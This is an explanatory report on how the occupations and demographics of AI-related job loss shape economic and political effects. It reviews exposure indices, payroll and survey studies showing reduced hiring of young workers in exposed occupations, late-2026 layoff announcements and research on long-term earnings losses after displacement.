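# How the occupations and demographics of AI job loss shape its economic and political effects

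## Why the number of jobs lost does not settle the effects

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good part of office work, including writing software, answering customers and drafting contracts. Public debate about the consequences usually focuses on how many jobs are lost or at risk. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a mid-2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal compared that forecast with the evidence and judged that AI's effect on total employment had likely been small so far.

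Two waves of job loss of the same size can have very different effects on shops, lenders, public budgets and elections, depending on who loses their jobs. A call-center worker with two weeks' pay in the bank will probably cut back at the supermarket within the month. A corporate lawyer with a brokerage account can live off savings for a year or more, but the treasury loses several times as much income tax as it does when the call-center worker is laid off.

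### Displacement, exposure, composition and incidence

*Displacement* is the loss of work to AI, machines or imports. Employers can displace people by laying them off or by not offering jobs they otherwise would have. Official American statistics cover only part of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) defines long-tenured displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job they had held for at least three years because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. By that definition, 3.3 million Americans lost long-held jobs from all causes between January 2023 and December 2025, according to the Bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2026). The count excludes a clerk laid off after two years and a graduate whom a firm would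 otherwise have hired.

The omission matters for AI in particular. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no economy-wide displacement in American payroll records through June 2026, but they found that 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen behind: their employment is 19 percent lower than if it had grown in step with that of young people in less exposed work. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report, and much less from firms letting them go. (How much of it AI caused is in dispute: the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) blames low hiring in every industry.)

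Someone who loses a job loses income that their household already relies on for rent, car payments and childcare, while someone who never gets the job loses only an expected income and may stay with parents, go back to school or take other work. The damage to people who are never hired is harder to see in the data, because a new graduate has no previous occupation for a survey to record, and one who stops looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed.

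*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is used for. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks of about 800 American occupations, and score each task. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2023 ratings many later studies reuse, scored a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Computer and mathematical jobs score 94 percent on this scale, and office and administrative jobs 90 percent. The ratings are based on the models of early 2023, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

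In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic examined which of these feasible tasks people already use the company's Claude models for at work. They gave full weight to uses that automate a task and half weight to uses that assist a worker. In computer and mathematical jobs, 94 percent of tasks were feasible, but the weighted share in use was 33 percent.

Neither figure forecasts job loss. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a worker who hands routine chores to AI and has more time for ideas, which makes the worker more valuable to the firm and may raise their wage. But if the job consists of only two tasks and AI takes over both, the worker loses the job. Imas adds that employers have the strongest incentive to automate jobs with few tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the scores with official projections of job growth to 2034. Projected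 growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of observed use, a slight relationship, and the 2023 feasibility ratings alone showed none. The measures also conflict. A review of this research by Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use.

*Composition* is the makeup of a group of lost jobs by occupation, pay, age, sex, education, household and place. *Incidence* is who ends up bearing a loss or receiving a gain, which can include people who never worked for the firm. When an insurer replaces claims clerks with software, the clerks lose their wages and the café near the office loses sales. The money the insurer saves goes to shareholders, policyholders (through lower premiums), the software vendor and the remaining staff. *Monetary Policy and the Redistribution Channel*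 (Auclert, 2019) shows that when a change in interest rates benefits some people and hurts others, this redistribution changes total spending if the two groups would spend different shares of an extra dollar. The same logic applies when income passes from clerks to shareholders.

### The general formula

For any one outcome, such as household spending or tax revenue, the effect of a wave of job loss is a sum over groups of people. For each group one multiplies the number of people affected by the income each loses in a year, by the number of years the loss lasts, and by how strongly the outcome responds to each dollar lost:

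E = Σ (N_g × L_g × D_g × R_g), summed over all groups g

Here N is the number of people, L is the yearly loss per person, D is how long the loss lasts, and R is the response per dollar. A job count adds up the N terms and leaves out L, D and R.

R depends on the outcome in question. For spending, it is the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the change in a household's spending for each dollar of change in its income. For income tax, it is roughly the tax rate that applied to the lost pay. For missed mortgage payments or votes, the formula is only a first approximation, because the response may not be proportional to lost pay. A family can pay the bank on time for months while its savings last and then stop altogether, and people may vote on lost standing or a half-empty main street as much as on lost pay. The formula also leaves out later effects, such as a shop cutting staff when its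 customers spend less, unless one adds the shop's workers as another group.

Multiplying the number of people who lose their jobs by the average worker's loss, duration and response gives the right total effect if those three terms are unrelated across groups. If they are related, the result can be wrong, because the average of a product is then generally not the product of the averages. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs for a year. Fifty of them lose $40,000 each and cut their spending by 80 cents for every dollar lost, and the other fifty lose $120,000 each and cut theirs by 20 cents. The average worker loses $80,000 and cuts spending by 50 cents per dollar, so multiplying the averages gives a fall in spending of $4 million. Adding up the groups gives $1.6 million plus $1.2 million, or $2.8 million, so the first figure is more than 40 percent too high.

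Multiplying the number of jobs lost by the average income loss and the average spending cut per dollar lost can also underestimate the total fall in spending. Suppose 100 workers each lose $80,000 a year. Half of them cut spending by 80 cents for each dollar of lost income and stay out of work for three years, while the other half cut spending by 20 cents and stay out for one year. The average worker loses $160,000 and the average cut is 50 cents per dollar, which gives an estimate of $8 million. The true total is $10.4 million, because the workers who cut spending most per dollar also lose the most income.

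In the equation for ordinary downturns in Patterson (2020), *The Matching Multiplier and the Amplification of Recessions*, the fall in total spending per dollar of lost national income equals the average worker's marginal propensity to consume (MPC) plus a covariance, which is positive when the workers with high MPCs are also those whose earnings drop most. Patterson estimated MPCs by age, sex, race and past pay from a long-running household survey, treating unemployment as the loss of income, and attached the estimates to Census Bureau earnings records. The average MPC out of lost pay was 0.5. Young, black and poor workers had higher MPCs, and the groups with high MPCs were also those whose earnings moved most with the economy. In the version published in 2023, she calculated that this overlap makes the economy-wide MPC 20 percent higher than it would be if recessions hit everyone's earnings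 alike.

Her estimate assumes that workers of the same age, sex, race and pay change their spending alike when they lose income, since the earnings records contain no spending data. It also describes recessions, in which income losses fall more heavily on workers who cut their spending more for each dollar lost. AI job loss may not follow that pattern. Job losses that began among well-paid professionals would take income from people who, if her pattern by pay holds, cut their spending by less for each dollar lost. An estimate based on the average worker would then overstate the fall in spending per dollar, whereas in a recession it would understate it.

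### Three invented cases

Three hypothetical groups illustrate the arithmetic. Each consists of 100,000 people who lose their jobs. That is a small wave by national standards, about one in every 1,550 American wage and salary jobs.

| Invented case | Who loses work | How | Yearly pay per job | Gross pay lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 clerical and customer-service workers | Layoffs | $45,000 | $4.5 billion |
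| B | 100,000 software, finance and legal professionals | Layoffs | $150,000 | $15 billion |
| C | 100,000 graduates aged 22 to 25 | Never hired | $60,000 | $6 billion |

The groups are invented, but the pay is realistic. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median annual pay in May 2025 was $45,010 for general office clerks and $44,770 for customer service representatives. For the occupations in case B, it was $135,980 for software developers, $159,670 for lawyers and $166,570 for financial managers.

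Case C falls between two measures of graduate pay. Workers aged 22 to 27 with a college degree average $26.87 an hour, or about $55,900 for a full-time year, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Gender and racial wage gaps are wide among young college graduates* (2026). Employers paid the class of 2024 an average starting salary of $65,677, according to a National Association of Colleges and Employers survey cited in Washington State University's *Average Starting Salary for Class of 2024 Shows Mild Gain*.

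A forecaster who knew only that 100,000 jobs had been lost would use the average wage to estimate the lost wages. The average was $69,770 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which implies a loss of about $7 billion a year. That estimate is one and a half times the true figure for case A and less than half the figure for case B. It is closest to the figure for case C, in which nobody officially lost a job.

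The table gives only N and L, not duration or response. Case B removes three and a third times as much pay from the economy as case A, so the product of duration and response would have to be three and a third times as large in case A to reduce spending by the same amount. If both groups stayed out of work equally long and the professionals cut their spending by 30 cents per dollar of lost pay, the clerical workers would have to cut theirs by a full dollar. Longer unemployment in case A could also close most of the gap, since three years of lost pay there comes to $13.5 billion, against $15 billion for one year in case B. If the outcome is a number of households, such as families behind on the rent, each household counts equally whatever its lost pay, and case A may well have the larger effect.

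Gross pay also overstates what people lose, since it leaves out taxes, severance, unemployment insurance and the next job. The overstatement is probably largest in case C. Early in 2026, 5.7 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, while 41.5 percent were underemployed, which the New York Fed defines as working in a job that does not typically require a degree. If everyone in case C became a receptionist at that occupation's median pay of $38,010, the yearly loss would shrink from $6 billion to $2.2 billion. But some of those graduates would presumably take jobs that people without degrees would otherwise have had, and those people's losses would also have to be counted.

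Pay can also fall without any job disappearing. Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, estimated that after 2023 real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in those with low exposure, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). They put the loss to the affected workers at $28 billion a year. This comparison alone cannot show that AI was the cause. But the estimated loss is larger than the gross pay lost in cases A, B and C combined, and a count of lost jobs would not include it.

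### Why trade and robots are the usual comparison

AI job loss is too recent to provide much evidence on how long its effects last or how people respond, so economists borrow from earlier episodes of job loss that are old enough to show what followed. The two they use most are the spread of industrial robots and the trade shock, the sudden growth of import competition, above all from China after 2000. Imports from China hit some local labor markets far harder than others, which let researchers compare them. Massenkoff and McCrory note, however, that studies of robots and employment reach opposing conclusions and that economists still debate how many jobs the trade shock eliminated.

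Trade and robots took jobs mostly from factory workers, whereas AI exposure is highest in office work. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30 percent who had no measured exposure, such as cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. The exposed group was 16 percentage points more likely to be female and earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent held graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. Pay still varies widely among highly exposed workers. Cases A and B both rank near the top for exposure, but their pay differs more than threefold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative employment to shrink between 2025 and 2035, but expects jobs for software developers and testers to grow by 10 percent.

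Job losses also differ in how geographically concentrated they are. Clerical work is not especially concentrated in particular local labor markets, which the Brookings review describes as somewhat encouraging because people who lose clerical jobs might find other work nearby. This also makes AI's effects harder to measure, because there may be few unaffected places to compare with the affected ones.

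Estimates of the effects of job loss from trade and robots are most reliable for people who resemble the factory workers they are based on. Applying them to case A assumes that a laid-off office clerk in a large city fares like a machinist in a mill town. Applying them to case B also assumes that they hold for workers with very different pay. Case C has a closer precedent in people who finished their education during a recession.

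## Who has lost work to AI so far

No official survey asks people whether AI took their job. Researchers instead either rank occupations by exposure to AI and check whether employment has grown more slowly in the most exposed ones, or compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Neither method counts displaced workers directly, and most of the disagreement in this research is about how else the compared groups differ.

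### What the exposure rankings show

These studies repeatedly use two rankings. One comes from the 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and the other is the observed exposure that the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory calculated from work-related use of Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory score an occupation by averaging over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes, and they count a task only if it appears often enough in the Claude data. The two measures can differ sharply. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorizing drug refills as fully feasible for AI, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it.

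Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67 percent. The highest-scoring occupations therefore include both well-paid and poorly paid office work, while 30 percent of workers score zero. Because the usage figures come only from Claude, occupations whose employers prefer another company's model will score too low.

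Exposed workers also have higher average pay and education in other rankings. Under Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) ranks jobs by a third index. In its survey data, 11.5 percent of workers in highly exposed occupations earned more than the maximum pay the survey records, compared with 0.7 percent in less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records and two national household surveys that women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age.

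So far, the gap between exposed and unexposed workers has opened among the youngest, which exposure rankings alone would not have predicted. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed workers are older on average than those with no exposure, so the rankings suggested that established professionals and long-serving office staff would lose work first.

### The payroll evidence

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They matched job titles to occupations, sorted the occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of exposure to AI, and tracked headcounts by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

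Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave a gap of 15 percent. Nearly half of the latest gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the 19 percent is not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared.

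Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent, compared with about 6 percent for the whole sample.

The gap represents a small number of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in a closely related ADP sample of 4.6 million workers, and 57 percent of that age group worked in the two most exposed fifths, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). That is about 194,000 young people in exposed jobs at the start. With 21 jobs missing for every 100, the shortfall is roughly 40,000 jobs, and AI may not have caused all of it.

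The finding that the gap comes mainly from hiring rests on hiring and separation rates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated. Separations among young workers have fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised them. Hiring also fell, and a gap in hiring rates opened between the two groups after 2022. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence that layoffs have risen among AI-exposed workers with college degrees.

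How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of automated use. It did not fall where people mostly use Claude as an aid, and in those occupations employment rose slightly for workers in their forties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and complements knowledge that comes with practice. Their evidence that AI replaces textbook knowledge is weak, since the pattern loses statistical significance once they account for education.

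Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base salaries grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but the differences are small compared with the gap in employment. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and equity, which are largest in the best-paid exposed jobs, so they are not enough to determine whether the Apollo economists were right that wages in exposed occupations have fallen behind.

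### How much of the gap is due to AI

Education may account for half or more of the gap in young people's employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points and was only just statistically significant. In a second sample of firms, it shrank from 19 points to 6 and was no longer significant. The smaller estimates are better if recent graduates are struggling because the pandemic damaged their schooling. But if AI does the kind of work that a degree prepares people for, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

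Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022. If it were only a correction for over-hiring, it should have ended then, but it continued for more than three years. Still, *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations before 2022, though the difference became significantly larger in 2022–2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly updates of the payroll figures, notes that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier part probably had other causes.

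The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young people's employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the ADP records, the gap for the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations grew faster in the survey. Changes the Census Bureau made to the survey's population weights may explain part of the disagreement. The gap therefore seems well supported in white-collar industries, but the ADP figure is doubtful for the whole economy.

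Firm-level studies can measure AI's effects more directly, and the best-designed one covers programmers. Firms that bought AI early were already hiring more than others, so a plain comparison of buyers and non-buyers would mislead. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon 2026) avoids this problem by using the timing of contract reviews. The study's 5,414 multinational firms employ 38 percent of American programmers. All of them already used GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and managing code, when it began selling its Copilot coding assistant to businesses in January 2023. These customers review their contracts on fixed schedules, and buying something new is easiest during a review. Firms whose reviews happened to fall early were therefore more likely to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

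A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. The reviews changed the Copilot decision at only a minority of firms, so the effect on those firms must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut quarterly technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people per firm to 39. Firms hired roughly 40 percent fewer junior software engineers. They hired as many experienced engineers as before, but chose ones with more experience and more advanced degrees. Separations did not rise. The same firms did not change their hiring of accountants, so a general budget squeeze at review time is unlikely to explain the drop in technical hiring.

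Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though the result is unlikely to help sell it. The data end in June 2025, before Copilot's main rivals had business versions, so later effects could be larger. But effects across the economy could be smaller than at these firms, because graduates rejected by multinationals may have found work at smaller companies. Raymond and Dillon also calculate that a general slump in technical work explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. That slump is easy to mistake for an effect of AI in comparisons between occupations.

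Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found a similar result using résumés and job advertisements. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to those that did not, senior employment barely changed, and advertisements for junior jobs increasingly left out the tasks AI can do. Without the purchasing calendar, their design cannot rule out other differences between the firms as the cause.

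*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had started AI projects within two years of ChatGPT's release, yet the paper found no detectable effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out changes larger than 2 percent. That result mostly describes people who had jobs, so it could miss graduates whom nobody hired. But according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at employment by age and found the American pattern of decline among young workers, unrelated to whether an employer encouraged the use of AI. If AI were causing this decline, one would expect it to be steepest where employers promote AI.

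Two other findings remain unresolved. Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that Tucker, a Census Bureau economist, used government records on almost all employers and found a 12.4 percent decline in employment among 22-to-24-year-olds in industries exposed to AI, and that Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to higher interest rates. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on ADP records and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer young hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles.

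### Why national unemployment has barely moved

People in their early twenties make up a small part of the labor force, which limits how much their missing jobs can raise the national unemployment rate. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates the effect using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. Its measure of 20-to-24-year-olds' employment in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Because the age group is about 9 percent of the labor force, the national rate would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points if all the missing young workers had become unemployed.

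In a labor force of roughly 170 million, that is still about 150,000 people, more than in case C. Atkinson and Yamco also found that the decline happened because fewer people moved straight into exposed jobs from outside the labor force, often from school. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed.

Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, used the same survey and found no significant change in the unemployment gap between highly exposed workers and those with no exposure. But they found that from 2024, the monthly rate at which 22-to-25-year-olds started jobs in highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, while the rate for unexposed occupations held steady at 2 percent. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, their entry into exposed jobs was 14 percent below its 2022 level, a drop that was only just statistically significant.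 Workers over 25 showed no such drop.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found little sign of a relationship between exposure to AI and employment across all ages, even after adjusting for differences between occupations. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) examined jobs gained and lost at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026 and also found no link to exposure. They say this result would appear if AI had no effect on jobs, but their model also predicts it if firms adopt AI gradually. In that model, a sudden jump in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, while the same jump spread over seven years cuts them by about a quarter of a percent.

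Their paper also gives a reason the payroll figures might overstate job losses. In the computing era, new firms accounted for all net job creation while existing firms shrank on balance, and jobs at new firms show up late in payroll statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample contains only firms that were present throughout. They found similar results when they included firms that came and went, but ADP has few very small clients, so a young programmer who joins a three-person startup would probably not appear in either sample.

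### What the null results can rule out

A result that researchers cannot distinguish from zero means little if the study could not have detected a large effect. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method would detect a rise of about one percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment relative to other workers', but a smaller rise could go unnoticed. Meng and Chen asked how much job loss AI could have caused without it showing up in the employment comparisons that found no effect.

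Meng and Chen start with surveys taken between late 2024 and mid-2026, in which employed Americans aged 18 to 64 reported spending between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and saving between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of their hours. That is about 0.36 hours, or 21 minutes, saved per hour of use. They then define an extreme case, "full conversion," in which employers turn all the saved time into lower employment. If workers in an occupation did 10 percent of their work with AI, full conversion would cut employment there by about 3.6 percent. Across the whole economy, the cut would be 1.4 to 2.2 percent, or very roughly 2 to 3.5 million American jobs.

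The next step is to connect AI use to occupations. Nobody has good data on AI hours for each occupation, so Meng and Chen assume that they rise in proportion to observed exposure. Their equation for an occupation is:

Δ log L = −q × D × u

Here L is employment, u is the occupation's observed exposure, and D converts exposure into the share of work time spent using AI. The term q is how much employment falls for each unit of that share. It is zero if AI has no net effect on jobs and about 0.36 under full conversion.

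Meng and Chen then returned to the Current Population Survey and re-estimated two published comparisons of exposed and less exposed workers, one by the Budget Lab and one by Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study. They took the largest job loss within each estimate's confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and solved the equation for q. This gave 0.39 for the Budget Lab comparison, where full conversion would be 0.36, and 0.45 for Chandar's, where it would be 0.35. Full conversion lies within both ranges, so the data cannot rule it out.

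Suppose, for example, that people in exposed jobs do 12 percent of their work with AI and people in the comparison group do 2 percent. If employers turned every saved hour into fewer jobs, employment in the exposed group would fall about 3.6 percent behind. A researcher whose confidence interval runs from a 1 percent gain to a 3.9 percent shortfall will report no significant effect, even though the interval includes that 3.6 percent shortfall.

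The result is the same but less precise in official wage and employment estimates for 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Meng and Chen calculate that the standard error would have to be 51 to 64 percent smaller for these data to rule out full conversion.

None of this is evidence that full conversion has happened. The estimates are close to zero, and the margin in the Budget Lab comparison is thin (0.39 against 0.36, or 0.38 after removing an earlier trend). Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made some of their choices after seeing the results. The calculation also assumes that all occupations respond alike and that displaced workers do not move into the less exposed jobs used as the comparison. Such moves would make the measured gap look bigger. The calculation does show that "no detectable effect" is compatible with anything from no job loss to the loss of millions of jobs.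 Better data on how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI would narrow that range.

### Layoff announcements in late 2026

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data stop in June 2026. The most current figures for the second half of the year come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the job cuts that American employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). They announced 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, 41 percent fewer than in the same period a year earlier.

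Challenger also records the reasons employers give for job cuts. Employers attributed 20,992 of November's cuts to AI, 28 percent of the total and more than sixteen times October's number, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, up 160 percent on the same period of 2025. That total is larger than any of the three invented cases, but it is less than one in every thousand American jobs.

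Technology companies have announced the most job cuts this year, but in November consumer goods makers led with 16,807, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest monthly total on record, Blumenfeld reports. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now also citing AI as part of long-term plans for how they organize work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October.

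These figures arrive within days and help show which industries have begun to reorganize, but they are a poor guide to who loses work. Challenger groups cuts by industry and state, so an insurer that cuts 1,000 jobs might be cutting claims clerks, as in case A, or lawyers and analysts, as in case B. Announced cuts are also plans, which companies can sometimes carry out without layoffs. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, which gives it time to let people retire or leave without replacing them. Employers also give the reasons for their own cuts, and may find it more flattering to credit new technology than to admit to weak sales. Finally, the figures miss employers that simply stop recruiting graduates, although the payroll and survey studies find most of the change in reduced hiring.

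### Who is affected by late 2026

Young people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI have been the first to lose work. On ADP's payrolls, the number of software developers and customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 has fallen, while the number of their older colleagues has grown. The decline has therefore affected both graduates seeking well-paid technical careers and young people answering phones. Employment of the youngest home health aides, whose work is mostly physical, has grown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same divergence between younger and older workers in occupations with few graduates, where it reached workers up to the age of 30. They infer that experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates. Case C is the closest of the three invented cases to what has happened, except that some of those affected never went to college.

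Women have lost more work than men, mainly because of the jobs they do. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample, 43.8 percent of women were in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 32.4 percent of men, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Within that fifth, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since November 2022 and young men's by 2.5 percent. But women's employment also grew more slowly than men's in the least exposed jobs, so most of the gap between those two rates probably has little to do with AI.

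Experienced workers have largely kept their jobs. Raymond and Dillon point out that earlier automation in the Netherlands displaced people who already had jobs, while robots in Germany mainly hurt young people entering the labor market. Generative AI has so far followed the German pattern. That could change if firms have no more hiring to cut, and the rise in AI-related layoff announcements outside the technology industry is a reason to keep checking whether it has.

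The missing income is harder to trace than the missing jobs because payroll records leave out people whom no firm hired. These studies therefore do not show what the young people who were not hired did instead, or for how long. They also do not measure adaptive capacity, the savings and transferable skills that would help an experienced clerk or programmer find other work if layoffs came.

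## Which workers recover after losing a job

Nearly two-thirds of the Americans who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A new job often pays less, though, and in earlier decades the earnings of many people who lost a long-held job still lagged ten or twenty years later. Economists call this lasting fall in earnings *scarring*, and they use the same word for the lower pay of people who start work in a weak job market. In the formula for a wave of job loss, L is the yearly loss per person from scarring and D is how long that loss lasts.

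### How researchers measure scarring

Researchers estimate what a layoff cost workers by comparing their pay with that of similar workers who kept their jobs. Comparing a worker's pay before and after the layoff would leave out the raises the worker would have had. Pay also often starts to fall before the layoff, for example when a struggling firm cuts overtime.

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) compares workers who lost their jobs with workers who kept them, using state records of what Pennsylvania employers paid each worker from 1974 to 1986. Workers who lost their jobs in the last three months of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in 1974–79, in 1987 dollars, which was $2,804 less than workers who stayed with one employer throughout. In 1986 the displaced workers earned $19,759, which was $8,008 less than those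 who stayed. The gap had grown by about $5,200, which is the estimated yearly cost of losing the job. About $2,100 of that is a fall in the displaced workers' own pay, and the other $3,100 is pay growth that the workers who stayed received and the displaced workers missed.

To cover everyone displaced between 1980 and 1986, the three economists estimated a single equation:

y_it = a_i + c_t + b × x_it + Σ_k (δ_k × S_k,it) + e_it

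Here y is what worker i earned in quarter t. The term a_i captures anything permanent about the worker, such as ability, c_t captures what happened to everyone's pay in that quarter, x is age and sex, and e is whatever remains unexplained. S_k equals 1 if the worker lost the job k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, with negative values of k for the quarters before the loss. Each δ_k is the earnings loss k quarters after the layoff. In Pennsylvania, the curve traced by these losses began to dip about three years before people left their firms.

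The comparison would overstate the losses if firms laid off people whose pay was going to stagnate anyway. To limit that problem, researchers usually study firms that shed at least 30 percent of their staff, where an individual's performance matters less. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) also reports that comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs with everyone at firms without them gave very similar losses. The choice of comparison group matters more, as the estimated losses shrink by about a quarter when the group also includes people who quit or lost jobs at firms without mass layoffs.

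These figures do not apply to every lost job. American employers lay off millions of people every quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, of them lose little. The Pennsylvania study covered people with at least six years at their firm, a group that made up about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally. A customer service representative laid off from a call center after eight months has much less to lose.

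### How much people lose, and for how long

Five years after losing their jobs, the Pennsylvania workers earned about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise, and their losses had hardly shrunk since the third year. At most a quarter of the loss came from time out of work, and the rest came from lower pay in later jobs. Jacobson and colleagues left out the roughly one in four displaced workers who never appeared in the state's earnings records again, because some of them had moved away or become self-employed. Including them would have made the losses about 15 percentage points larger.

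Davis and von Wachter used national Social Security records to follow men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005, after at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. Over twenty years, the men lost earnings equal to an average of 1.7 years of their pre-layoff pay, with future pay discounted by 5 percent a year.

Men lost much more pay when they lost their jobs in a weak economy. Those who lost them when national unemployment was below 5 percent lost about one year of pay, compared with 2.8 years when it was 8 percent or higher. The first-year loss was 25 percent for job losses in expansions and 39 percent for those in recessions. Ten to twenty years later, the loss was still about 10 percent for the expansion group and 15 to 20 percent for the recession group. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, so the national pattern suggests that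 people laid off now will lose relatively little. But clerks could lose more if employers stop hiring them while the national rate stays low.

Local conditions mattered too. Workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, at the worst point of the steel slump, were 34 percent behind after five years. Workers displaced in Philadelphia in 1985, when that city was thriving, were 19 percent behind.

Davis and von Wachter's estimates by age and sex are as follows.

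| Who lost a long-held job | Pay lost, in years of previous pay | Share of expected earnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 21–50 | 1.5 | 11% |
| Men aged 21–30 | 2.1 | 10% |
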